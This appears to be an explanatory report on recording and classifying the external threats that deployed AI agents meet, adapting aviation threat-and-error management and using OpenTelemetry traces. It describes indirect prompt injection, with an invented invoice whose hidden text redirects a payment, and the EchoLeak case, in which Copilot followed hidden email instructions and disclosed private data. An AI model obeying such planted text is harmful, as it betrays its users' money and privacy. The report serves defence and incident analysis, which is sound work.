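# Recording and classifying hazardous inputs and tool failures encountered by deployed AI agents

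## What an external threat to an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A company might use one to answer customer emails, pay invoices or repair a faulty program, which can involve reading documents, querying databases, sending messages and changing files. Much of what the agent reads comes from people and systems that its operator does not control. Some of this material is hostile, such as a web page containing hidden instructions to forward a password. The agent may also encounter data and tools that are broken or out of date, such as a spreadsheet with its columns shifted, a search tool that times out or a supplier's site that has moved.

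An external threat to an AI agent is an event or condition that the agent did not cause but must handle to keep its task safe. To know how often their agents meet such threats and how well the agents cope, operators need a record of each encounter, including the ones that ended well. The practice of counting threats separately from the errors they provoke comes from airline safety, as does much of the vocabulary. Airline safety uses "threat" more broadly than computer security, where the word usually implies an attacker. A thunderstorm is a threat to a flight, and a timeout can likewise be a threat to an agent's task.

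### The agent loop and where outside content enters it

Agents differ a good deal in construction, but most run some version of the same loop. At the centre is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text in reply. Ordinary software around the model stores the text and runs the tools. The stored text is the agent's context, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes how it grows:

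1. The context begins with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and lays down rules. The user's request joins it.
2. The software sends the whole context to the model, which returns a decision: call a tool, or give a final answer.
3. If the decision is a tool call, the software runs the tool.
4. The tool acts on the environment. It fetches a page, say, or sends an email.
5. The tool's response goes into the context, and the loop returns to step 2 until the model judges the task complete.

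Outside content enters most obviously at step 5, but it can also enter elsewhere. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents, lists six entry points: tool descriptions, tool returns, retrieved documents, the agent's memory, installed skills (packaged instructions for a type of task) and messages from other agents. Content from any of these can become evidence for a later decision, and can stay in the context for many steps before it has any effect. The cause of an error may therefore appear in the run's log long before the error itself.

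An agent cannot simply ignore outside input, because the same documents that may contain a threat also contain facts it needs. *ARGUS* points out that users leave a lot unsaid. They ask an agent to pay a bill without saying which one, or to send a message without specifying its wording, and the agent has to find the missing details at runtime.

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP software kits a month. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server. In one example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a server answers a weather query with a line of text (New York,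 72°F, partly cloudy) and a field named isError, which the server sets to false. If the server's weather feed had frozen the day before and the server had not detected the fault, the agent would receive a result in exactly the same form. This would be a silent failure, a tool failure that returns a plausible result and no error message.

Indirect prompt injection is a hostile threat in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, to redirect it from its user's task. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, begins its account with 2023 work by Abdelnabi and colleagues, who showed that instructions hidden in web pages, emails or documents could take effect when a model read them. The attack works because system instructions, user requests and tool outputs reach the model as one continuous sequence. *Assessing Automated Prompt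 Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that only markers in the text distinguish one from another. Nothing in the model's architecture separates them, so a model trained to follow instructions is likely to follow instructions wherever they come from.

Planted text might do no more than slant a chatbot's answer. An agent can also act on what it reads, so planted text may lead it to suppress or falsify information, take actions nobody asked for, or expose private material. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists all of these among the possible effects.

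Hostile content can consist of forged data without any instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* distinguishes attacks that inject instructions from attacks that inject agent data, which is the information an agent gathers or generates during a run and bases its decisions on. The paper calls both indirect prompt injection. From here on, this report uses that term only for planted instructions and classifies forged data as a separate type of hostile input. This distinction matters because a detector that looks for commands will probably miss a false account number.

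### Threats and errors in aviation

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Texas began working with airlines to place observers in the cockpits of ordinary scheduled flights. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) describes how the observation form developed. The first version covered teamwork, and a later one added the crew's errors and their outcomes. Because a list of errors didn't show the conditions in which crews had made them, the researchers then added threats, which led to the threat and error management model.

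A threat, in that model, is an event or error that meets three conditions:

- it occurs outside the influence of the flight crew, which means that the crew did not cause it;
- it increases the operational complexity of the flight;
- it requires the crew's attention and management if the flight is to keep its safety margins.

An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from what the crew or the airline intended. Merritt and Klinect write that threats come "at" the crew, while errors come "from" the crew. Other people's mistakes therefore count as threats. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives the example of ground staff loading the wrong amount of fuel, which the pilots then have to deal with.

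The model then divides threats by origin. Environmental threats lie outside the airline's direct control and include weather, terrain and air traffic control. Airline threats arise within flight operations and include aircraft malfunctions, late paperwork and chart errors. This division helps identify who can act on a threat. An airline can remove or reduce its own threats at source, as SKYbrary's *Threat and Error Management (TEM) in Flight Operations* explains, but the crew has to deal with a thunderstorm when it occurs.

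A mismanaged threat is one that induces or is linked to a crew error. In Merritt and Klinect's example, a faded airport sign (the threat) confuses the crew, who turn down the wrong runway (the error). The aircraft is now somewhere it should not be, which they call an undesired aircraft state. This state reduces safety margins, but the crew can still recover from it.

Their figures come from 4,532 flights observed in 25 airline audits between 2002 and 2006. Observers logged 19,053 threats, or 4.2 per flight, typically about three from the environment and one from the airline. Only 3% of flights met no threat, and 17% met seven or more. Crews managed about 90% of the threats successfully. These were routine flights, so the figures suggest that threats are a normal part of the work.

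In the 90% figure, a threat counted as managed if it did not contribute to a crew error. That includes threats the crew handled skilfully, but apparently also threats that would have passed harmlessly whatever the crew did. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often threats did not contribute to errors than of why they didn't.

An airline that looks only at how often each type of threat occurs, or only at how often crews mismanage it, could also put its effort in the wrong place. Crews mismanaged 13% of aircraft threats, such as malfunctions, 12% of air traffic control threats and 11% of bad-weather threats. Aircraft threats had the highest rate, but they made up only about 13% of all threats, while air traffic control accounted for about a quarter. As a result, crews mismanaged roughly 570 threats from air traffic control and 320 from the aircraft, so Merritt and Klinect call air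 traffic control the most problematic source.

Some evidence suggests that such records change practice. Continental Airlines ran the first full audit of this type in 1996, learned among other things that it had no clear guidelines on when to abandon a landing, and gave all its pilots a one-day course. A repeat audit in 2000 found 70% fewer approaches that failed the airline's criteria for stability. The airline's own safety director reported that figure. There was no comparison group, so other changes during those four years could account for some or all of the reduction.

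### Carrying the model over to AI agents

The aviation sources apply threat and error management only to aviation. In 2006 Merritt and Klinect reported efforts to adapt it to air traffic control, flight dispatch and ramp work. Researchers have applied other safety methods to AI agents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three to an imagined AI company that uses coding agents internally. These methods look for unsafe control actions, gaps in published safety plans, and hazards that build up through ordinary variation in how people work. They also considered and set aside five older techniques, including fault trees. Threat and error management was not among the methods they applied or set aside. Applying it to AI agents here is thus a new adaptation, and nobody appears to have tested it.

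The definitions themselves transfer with little change. The agent takes the place of the crew. An agent error is an action or omission by the agent that departs from what its user or operator intended, and a mismanaged threat is an external threat that leads to an agent error. Take an invented case, an agent that pays a company's suppliers:

| Kind of threat | What the agent meets | Managed | Mismanaged |
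|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | Hidden text in an invoice gives a new bank account and orders payment into it | The agent pays the account on file and reports the text | The agent pays the new account |
| Malformed input | A supplier's file has lost its decimal points, so 1,250.00 reads as 125000 | The agent checks the purchase order and asks a clerk | The agent pays a hundred times too much |
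| Tool failure | The balance tool returns last week's figure and no error message | The agent sees the old date and queries the bank again | The agent overdraws the account |
| Environmental change | The payment server adopts a new version of MCP, and the agent's software still relies on the old one | The agent stops and reports an unfinished payment | The agent loses track of a payment and makes it twice |

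The fourth row reflects a real change. The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 replaced a design in which the two sides could hold a continuing session with one built on separate requests and responses. The Agentic AI Foundation page describes this as a break with the earlier standard. Such a change can affect an agent even when its own code stays the same.

The split by origin also applies to agents, with the deployment site (the organisation, product or installation whose runs are counted together) replacing the airline. A stranger's invoice is an environmental threat. The company's own balance tool and payment server are site threats, which the company could fix without changing the agent. The malformed file could be either, depending on whose software dropped the decimal points.

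Some borderline cases need a rule before counting begins. If the agent sends a tool a badly formed request and gets an error message, the event is an agent error, not an external threat, because the agent caused the failure. A wrong message from a second agent is external to the first, just as a dispatcher's mistake is external to the pilots. Notes in the agent's memory are harder to classify. The agent wrote them, but if a note repeats instructions from a poisoned web page, the threat came from outside. It is probably best to trace a note's content to its origin wherever the log allows.

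The analogy has weak places, and they affect what a record of agent threats can show.

Attackers can adapt to an AI agent's defences, whereas airlines can expect next year's thunderstorms to resemble this year's. An attacker whose planted text fails can reword it and try again, and software can do much of the rewording. A high rate of managed injections therefore describes one defence against one set of attackers over one period, and it may fall even if the agent doesn't change. This applies only to hostile threats; malformed files and timeouts behave much more like weather.

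Copies of an agent are also more likely than flight crews to make the same mistakes. Crews differ in training, habits and rest, so one crew's mistakes are only a weak guide to another's. An operator may run thousands of copies of one agent with the same model and system prompt, and a planted text that misleads one copy will tend to mislead many others. If a thousand runs each meet one threat and a hundred go wrong, all hundred failures might come from a single web page, whereas the same result among flight crews would suggest a hundred more or less separate lapses. However, one correction can reach every copy of an agent at once, which is much faster than an airline can retrain its pilots.

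The most serious difficulty is that an agent may not notice a threat. Aviation has a milder form of this problem. SKYbrary uses the term "latent threats" for those the crew may be unable to see from inside the situation, such as an optical illusion or a flaw in equipment design, and leaves them for later safety analysis to uncover. Crews also miss their own errors. About 45% of the errors in the archive went undetected or drew no response from the crew, and they were recorded only because a trained observer was sitting behind the pilots. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may treat it as part of the job, and one that receives a plausible wrong number has no error message to react to. An agent's own account will therefore be least complete for the threats that fooled it. The record has to draw on a source that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, and the first candidate is the trace,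 the time-ordered log of everything that went in and out during a run.

Errors are also harder to identify for agents than for pilots. Pilots work to written procedures, and ICAO's observers count a departure from a procedure or checklist as an error even if it has no consequences. Agents often work from a one-line request. If an agent pays the older of two open bills, whether that was an error depends on what the user intended, which may not be in the log.

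Even in aviation, the path from threat to error is not always straightforward, as SKYbrary acknowledges. About 30% of the undesired aircraft states in the archive began with a mismanaged threat, and the rest came from errors not linked to one. If agents resemble crews in this respect, a perfect record of external threats would still leave a large share of failures unexplained.

### Threat, vulnerability, hazard and incident

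People who work on AI safety also use the words vulnerability, hazard and incident, sometimes as if they were interchangeable with threat. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published definitions for two of them. An AI incident, according to Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They recognise four types:

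- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial harm counts as harm to property, so a payment to a thief qualifies. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. Near misses are hazards under these definitions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions unchanged.

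A vulnerability is a weakness in the agent or its set-up that allows a threat to do damage. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* uses the word this way to describe the missing boundary between instructions and data. A vulnerability exists even when nobody is attacking, whereas a threat appears during a run.

For the supplier-payment agent, hidden text in an invoice is an external threat, and the agent's inability to tell that text from a genuine instruction is a vulnerability. If the agent prepares a payment to the thief's account and a clerk stops it, the agent has mismanaged the threat, and the event is a hazard because no harm occurred. If the payment goes through, the event is an incident.

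The categories overlap in places. The OECD's notion of a hazard includes elements of an AI system's design, training and operating context, so a vulnerability can be a hazard before any threat has appeared. A timeout that delays a trivial lookup by two seconds may need handling but is very unlikely to lead to any of the four harms. If the agent ignores the hidden text and pays the right account, two careful people could disagree about whether the event was a hazard, depending on how generously they read "plausibly". For counting, it is safer to record the threat and the outcome separately and decide later whether to label the event a hazard.

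Other bodies define incidents differently. Perset, Aranda and Rispal note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, includes near harms as well as actual ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists how far a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions for describing a reporting system. Two files with "incident" in their titles may therefore record quite different kinds of events.

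### Why a file of incidents is not enough

The aviation archive suggests how much an operator would miss by keeping only incidents, in the strict sense of events with harm. Crews met 19,053 threats, and observers recorded 2,589 undesired aircraft states. About 30% of those states, or some 780, began with a mismanaged threat, which is about four for every hundred threats. Most of those cases did not end in harm either, since a crew can still recover from an undesired state. A file that began at actual harm would therefore have left out more than 95% of the threats. The proportion for agents could be quite different, so the aviation figure should not be applied to them, but the stages come in the same order and each one filters out most of the cases that went well.

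Incident files that record only losses leave out evidence about what works. ICAO told airlines in 2002 that successful handling far outnumbers failure, and that an industry that studies only its failures never learns how the successes came about. For example, if an agent checks a suspicious account number against the purchase order and nobody loses money, an incident file has no entry for the check, even though it is worth copying.

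The file also doesn't show whether a threat is common and handled well by the agents, or rare and handled badly. If one agent has five incidents after receiving 5,000 poisoned invoices and another has five after receiving 50, the file records five incidents for each, although the second agent's failure rate is a hundred times higher.

Voluntary reports of near misses help only in part. ICAO describes how staff develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures and faulty equipment until the shortcuts feel normal and nobody thinks to report them. At a deployment site, for example, a tool might fail every morning, an engineer might set the agent to retry until it works, and within a month nobody would think to report the failure. Public collections are even further removed from daily operations. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards finds its cases in news reports, and newspapers have little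 reason to cover a task that an agent completed correctly. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the reported cases are likely to be only a subset of the total.

Incident investigation is still necessary. ICAO retains it because accidents show which combinations of behaviour and circumstance lead to disaster, and without that knowledge an observer of normal flights would have no basis for calling anything unsafe. The same should hold for agents. For example, a retry after a timeout looks harmless in a log until an investigation finds that a supplier received the same payment twice.

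## Logging agent runs and writing the record

A threat record is a short structured entry for one encounter with an external threat. Most of its contents come from the trace, the log of the agent's run, so the trace has to come first. If the trace omits the text of an invoice, nobody can tell a month later whether the invoice contained planted instructions, even if the record is well designed.

### Traces and spans

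Each logged operation in a trace, such as a call to the model or a tool, is called a span. A span has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled fields. It usually also points to the span that started it, so the spans of a run form a tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for naming spans and fields so that software from different makers can read the same logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* uses `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses `execute_tool` for one tool call and usually `chat` for a call to the model. An invented run of the supplier-payment agent might produce the trace below, in which every later span is a child of the first.

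| Span | What happened | What the log contains by default |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent supplier-payments` | The whole run | Agent name and version, start and end times |
| `chat` | The model decided to open an invoice | Model name, amount of text processed |
| `execute_tool read_invoice` | The tool returned an invoice with a false bank account in hidden text | No error, no invoice text |
| `chat` | The model decided to check the balance | Model name, amount of text processed |
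| `execute_tool get_balance` | The tool did not answer in time | `error.type` = `timeout` |
| `execute_tool get_balance` | On a retry, the tool returned last week's balance | No error, no balance |
| `chat` | The model decided to pay | Model name, amount of text processed |
| `execute_tool send_payment` | The tool paid the false account | No error, no account number |

The agent encountered three external threats in this run: a timeout, hidden text and an old balance. Only the timeout caused a tool call to end in an error. OpenTelemetry requires the `error.type` field when an operation ends in an error. Its value is a short class of error, such as `timeout` or `500`, with `_OTHER` as a fallback. The field makes these failures easy to count, but a search on it would miss the hidden text and the old balance.

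Other fields identify the agent and its version, the conversation, the model that the software requested, and the model that responded. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* gives an example in which a specific dated version of gpt-4o answers a request for gpt-4o. A threat record needs the name of the responding model because a provider can change the version behind a general name while the agent's code stays the same.

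The tool span has fields for the tool's name, type and description, but none for its version. An operator who wants to know whether a fault began with a new release has to add that field.

When a tool runs on someone else's MCP server, the agent's software and the server produce separate traces, and nothing connects them unless both sides pass along a shared identifier. Greptime explains that the MCP conventions OpenTelemetry added in version 1.39 allow the server's span to sit beneath the agent's. In the case of the old balance, the fault may be visible only in the server's span, which the operator may never see if another company runs the server.

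A trace also covers only the operations that someone has set up logging for. Many companies send their model traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the model providers. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that a gateway captures only the calls that pass through it. Tools that run locally, document searches and the agent's planning steps need separate logging.

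### Message content is off by default

OpenTelemetry records tool arguments, tool results, system prompts and messages only if the operator opts in, although these are the texts that could reveal a planted instruction or a wrong figure. It leaves them out by default because they are often sensitive and bulky, storing them costs money, regulations may apply, and the engineers who look at timings shouldn't necessarily see customers' emails.

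OpenTelemetry lets developers record no content, record it on the spans themselves, or keep it in separate storage with a reference on the span. It suggests recording content on the spans for settings such as testing before release, and using separate storage, which can have its own access rules, for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage is the best fit for studying external threats because an analyst can count tool calls without reading anyone's private messages, and can open the content of a single call when there is a reason to.

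Many sites keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Under this design, code that uploads content to separate storage should run whether or not the sample includes the span. The operator can therefore keep the evidence for a call whose span it discards, but it then has to store its own identifiers with the content. The April 2026 text still has only a note to document a common format for references to the stored content, so sites will probably write them differently for now.

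Sampling can also distort which threats appear common. If a site keeps every run that contains an error but only one in a hundred of the rest, its log will overrepresent timeouts relative to silent failures. The log should therefore include the sampling rule and the date it took effect.

### Changing field names

In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still marked its agent conventions "Development", meaning their names and structures could change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 had moved all the generative AI conventions to a separate repository so the group responsible for them could work at its own pace. When Wang checked on 21 August, the new repository still had the "Development" label and no official release.

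OpenTelemetry has already renamed or removed some fields. According to *Gen AI*, its register of field names, `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, and two fields that count input and output text were also renamed. The project removed the old fields for prompts and completions without a direct replacement. Software that already used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep the old names until the operator switches on the new ones. Two sites running the same logging library can therefore produce different fields, depending on one setting.

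Mismatched field names tend to go unnoticed. Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that they put zeros in a dashboard without any error message. Groves compared more than a dozen logging products and found that some added their own prefixes to the fields and one sent every value as text, including numbers. Another, OpenLIT, recorded tool calls as fields on the parent span instead of creating separate `execute_tool` spans. Groves's ranking is one engineer's judgement, and these products change quickly, but in October a talk abstract for Open Source Summit Europe (2026) still described competing conventions with incompatible names.

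The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose that three sites each make 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 time out, and that an analyst counts `execute_tool` spans at each:

- Site A logs each call once. The analyst finds 10,000 calls and 100 timeouts, a rate of 1%.
- Site B uses a library that attaches tool calls to the parent span. The analyst finds no calls and no timeouts.
- Site C has two logging layers that both record every call, a duplication Groves warns about. If only one of them records errors, the analyst finds 20,000 calls and 100 timeouts, a rate of 0.5%.

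All three sites have the same tools and the same reliability. To catch differences in their logging, Groves advises operators to inspect the raw spans and check them against the conventions with OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool. An engineer could also do a simple trial run by making an agent call ten tools, forcing one of them to time out, and confirming that the log contains ten calls and one timeout. Each site should also note which version of the conventions its logs follow. Otherwise, an analyst who finds a sudden drop in errors can't tell whether the tools improved or a field was renamed.

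### Finding the causes of an error

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the question an investigator asks after something has gone wrong, and work back to the information that would answer it. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how people built the agent: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is their word for the ordinary software around the model.
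- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use. They concern the task, the tools and the information available.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in what the agent did. The agent may fail to notice something (observation), misjudge what it means (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out a sound choice wrongly (action execution).

Ezell and colleagues stress that the last group describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind. They accept that the groups can overlap, and advise investigators to choose the label that is most useful for finding a remedy.

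In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, external threats are contextual factors, many vulnerabilities are system factors, and an agent error often involves a cognitive error. The categories don't match exactly, because their contextual factors also include a vague request, which comes from the agent's own user, and an agent's excessive permissions, which are a vulnerability.

Separating cognitive errors is useful because different errors can produce the same result but need different fixes. For example, the supplier-payment agent reads the hidden text and pays the thief. It may never have looked up the account on file (observation). It may have taken the hidden text for a genuine notice from the supplier (understanding), or noticed that the two accounts conflicted and paid the new one anyway (decision-making). Or it may have chosen the right account but copied the wrong number into the payment call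 (action execution). Requiring the agent to look up the account would fix the first error but not the last.

To tell such cases apart, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Ezell and colleagues set out which items bear on which causes:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts, logs of the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
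| User prompts, outside content such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning traces, model responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documents, change logs, internal files | Yes | No | No |
| Settings such as version and random seed, access to the model (mainly for reconstructing the event) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool identity, version, permissions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

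The second row seems too strict. An investigator can hardly judge whether an agent misunderstood an invoice without reading the invoice. Outside content is probably necessary for diagnosing cognitive errors too, even if it isn't enough alone.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, are relevant to all three groups, but they are not a full account of how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that this reasoning does not always match the process behind the output, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to check against the agent's actions. Their framework is a proposal. They apply it to one case and do not test whether two investigators working separately would reach the same diagnosis.

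### What to report and what to retain

Complete logs contain names, addresses, account numbers and private messages, so an operator can't share them freely. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate the information that goes into every incident report from the information that the developer or operator keeps for investigators who request it.

| Area | In the report | Retained, and shared on request |
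|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the scaffolding, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, settings that are not sensitive | Training and design documents, evaluation results, change logs |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do, what access it requires, what it collects about the user | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, the tool's state before and after, errors and their causes |

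The same division suits threat records. The record corresponds to the report. It is short, contains little personal data and can last for years. The trace and its stored content correspond to the retained part and may last only weeks.

Retention periods differ between providers and between customers. Ezell and colleagues collected the terms that applied in May 2025. At that time, Anthropic stored an organisation's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Providers revise their terms, so an operator should check its current contract and write down the retention period and the date next to its logging settings.

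Those periods apply to the provider's copy. An operator can keep its own trace for longer, subject to privacy law and its promises to customers, and it often needs to. If a supplier complains after 45 days that a payment never arrived, a log kept for 30 days will already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the operator can extend when an investigation begins. They also suggest longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions.

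Extending retention only for suspicious runs makes threats harder to count, because the logs that remain will be those that a detector or a person flagged. Logs of missed threats will be deleted on the normal schedule. Keeping a small random sample of the other runs for the same longer period would help.

Careless redaction can also destroy the evidence. If a program replaces every bank account number with the same row of asterisks, a reviewer of the supplier-payment case sees identical asterisks on the invoice, on file and in the payment, and can't tell that the accounts differed. If the program instead gives each number its own consistent label (account 1, account 2), the reviewer can see the switch without learning either number. Operators should also keep the exact wording of the planted text, because it is often the best clue to where else the text has appeared. But if an operator later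 has an AI model read its records, the model will encounter the same instructions and could follow them, so the text should stay in separate storage and out of the record's free-text fields.

### What counts as one encounter

An encounter is one external threat reaching one agent run. It begins when the content or condition first reaches the run, even if a filter removes it before the model reads it. If filtered content were not counted, a site with a good filter would appear to receive no attacks. The encounter lasts as long as the same cause persists in that run.

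A few rules cover most of the difficult cases:

- If a tool times out five times in a row, that is one encounter with a repeat count of five. If the tool recovers and later fails again, the second failure gets its own record.
- Different causes in one run get separate records. An invoice with hidden text and missing decimal points produces two.
- The same cause in different runs also gets separate records, which share a cause identifier.
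- If an agent passes planted text to a second agent, or saves it in memory and reads it in a later run, the new agent or run gets its own record with a link to the earlier one.

If 200 runs each try the balance tool five times during an outage, the result is 1,000 failed calls, 200 encounters and one outage. A team planning server capacity may care about the number of calls, researchers studying how agents cope need the number of encounters, and whoever decides what to repair first should know that all the failures had one cause. An analyst can recover all three figures if each record includes a repeat count and a cause identifier.

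A digital fingerprint (a short code computed from the content) will match two web pages that contain the same planted text. If the attacker has reworded the text, a person has to judge whether the two belong together, and the right answer may be "unknown". No standard settles these questions for agents. Other rules could work as well, provided that every site in a comparison follows the same ones. A public catalogue counts cases rather than runs, so it needs different rules for merging.

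### The fields of a threat record

The following fields are a proposal for a minimum. Most come from the trace, and someone has to supply the others.

| Field | What to enter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the threat reached the run, and when someone or something first flagged it | Span times, detector log |
| Site | The deployment site whose totals include the run | Operator |
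| Agent | Identifier and version | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Model | The model that responded | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Tool | Name and version | `gen_ai.tool.name`, plus a version field that the operator adds |
| Kind of threat | A category from the codebook | Reviewer or detector |
| Entry channel | Tool description, tool return, retrieved document, memory, skill or message from another agent | Position in the trace |
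| Cause and repeats | The shared cause identifier and the number of repeats in this run | Reviewer, trace |
| Evidence pointer | Trace and span identifiers, location and fingerprint of stored content, date on which it expires | Trace, content storage |
| Detection | Error message, automated detector and its version, agent's own report, human review or outside report | Detector log, reviewer |
| Response | What the agent and its scaffolding did next | Trace |
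| Outcome | Whether an agent error followed, and any realized harm | Trace, reviewer, affected people |
| Codebook version | The edition of the rules that the reviewer followed | Reviewer |

The codebook defines each category and gives rules for choosing between them. Its version matters because a changed definition can look like a change in what agents encounter. If a new edition starts to count slow replies as tool failures, the number of recorded failures will rise even if the tools work as they did before.

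The outcome field should distinguish harm that a real party suffered (realized harm) from harm that researchers showed to be possible. A mistaken payment that a clerk stops in time is an agent error with no realized harm.

An analyst can distinguish a rise in attacks from an improvement in detection only if each record's detection field names the detector and its version. If a site installs a better detector in March and finds twice as many planted instructions in April, the attacks may not have increased at all. OpenTelemetry has a standard event for evaluation results, with fields for a name, a score, a label and an explanation, and a site could use it to attach the detector's result to the trace. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry only carries the result; other software has to perform the evaluation.

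### "Unknown" and "none"

Every field in the record needs separate values for "unknown" and "checked, none found". OpenTelemetry (2026) raised the same problem in a November blog post, which noted that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

Blank fields are common in traces and often ambiguous. OpenTelemetry defines the tool result as the content, if any, that a successful call returned. A missing result could mean that the call failed, that the tool had nothing to return, or that the operator never turned on content recording. Someone who copies the blank into a threat record leaves later readers with the same ambiguity.

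Treating "unknown" as "none" also makes a site look safer than the evidence supports. Suppose a site has 200 records, of which 10 show realized harm, 130 show none, and 60 are unknown because nobody found out whether harm occurred.

- If the analyst counts the unknowns as harmless, the rate of harm is 10 out of 200, or 5%.
- If the analyst leaves them out, it is 10 out of 140, or about 7%.
- If all the unknown cases were in fact harmful, it would be 70 out of 200, or 35%.

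The evidence supports a range of 5% to 35%. A second site that investigated all 200 cases and found harm in 20 would have a rate of 10%. That looks worse than 5%, although the first site may well have had more harm. Merging the two values can therefore make a site look safer because it investigated less.

Two other field values are useful. "Not applicable" is for a field that has no meaning in the case, such as the tool version when a threat arrived in a message from another agent. "Withheld" means that somebody has the information but has not released it, so an investigator can still ask for it, unlike information that was never logged.

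### A record for EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's work email. Researchers at Aim Labs, a security team, showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information without any action by the user. They reported it, and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study, and the record below follows their account of the public evidence.

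| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Run: unknown. Publication: 2025 |
| Site | A researchers' test; installation unknown |
| Agent | Microsoft 365 Copilot; version unknown |
| Model | Unknown |
| Tool | Unknown |
| Kind of threat | Indirect prompt injection |
| Entry channel | An email in an inbox that Copilot could read; unknown whether it arrived as a tool return or a retrieved document |
| Cause and repeats | CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public list of software vulnerabilities; number of attempts unknown |
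| Evidence pointer | Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' published account; trace unavailable |
| Detection | Outside report by researchers |
| Response | Copilot followed the hidden instructions, and its scaffolding blocked neither the email nor the disclosure; reasoning unknown |
| Outcome | Agent error: yes, private information disclosed in the demonstration. Realized harm: unknown |
| Codebook version | None |

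Only the fields for the kind of threat, the detection and the codebook version are complete. "None" is the correct entry for the codebook version because certainly nobody applied a codebook. Microsoft presumably knows which model and version were running, so an investigator could reasonably change those entries from "unknown" to "withheld" after asking the company.

Realized harm stays "unknown" because Ezell and colleagues describe an extraction by researchers and mention no attack on a customer, which doesn't show that anyone looked for one. If a vendor reported searching and finding no affected customers, the entry could become "none found", with the vendor named as the source. The strength of that evidence would depend on how far back the vendor's logs went.

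The public evidence also does not fully establish the cause. Ezell and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted request, or may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Marking outside content more clearly might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second. Investigators would need the email that Copilot read, the intermediate prompts and outputs, and any reasoning traces to determine which happened. They would also need documents on Copilot's defences and the later fix to judge whether that fix was adequate.

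The EchoLeak record is useful because it documents how planted text reached a widely used agent and got past its defences. It can't be used to calculate a rate, because that requires a measure of exposure, meaning the number of runs, tool calls or documents in which the threat could have appeared. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how many emails Copilot read while the vulnerability was open.

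## Detecting hostile and malformed inputs

Planted instructions and damaged spreadsheets usually reach an agent without any error message, so operators run detectors. These programs examine incoming content and flag what looks dangerous.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real threats that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real threats. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A detector with a low false-positive rate can still have poor precision, because harmless items vastly outnumber hostile ones in most channels.

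### What a detector can observe in each channel

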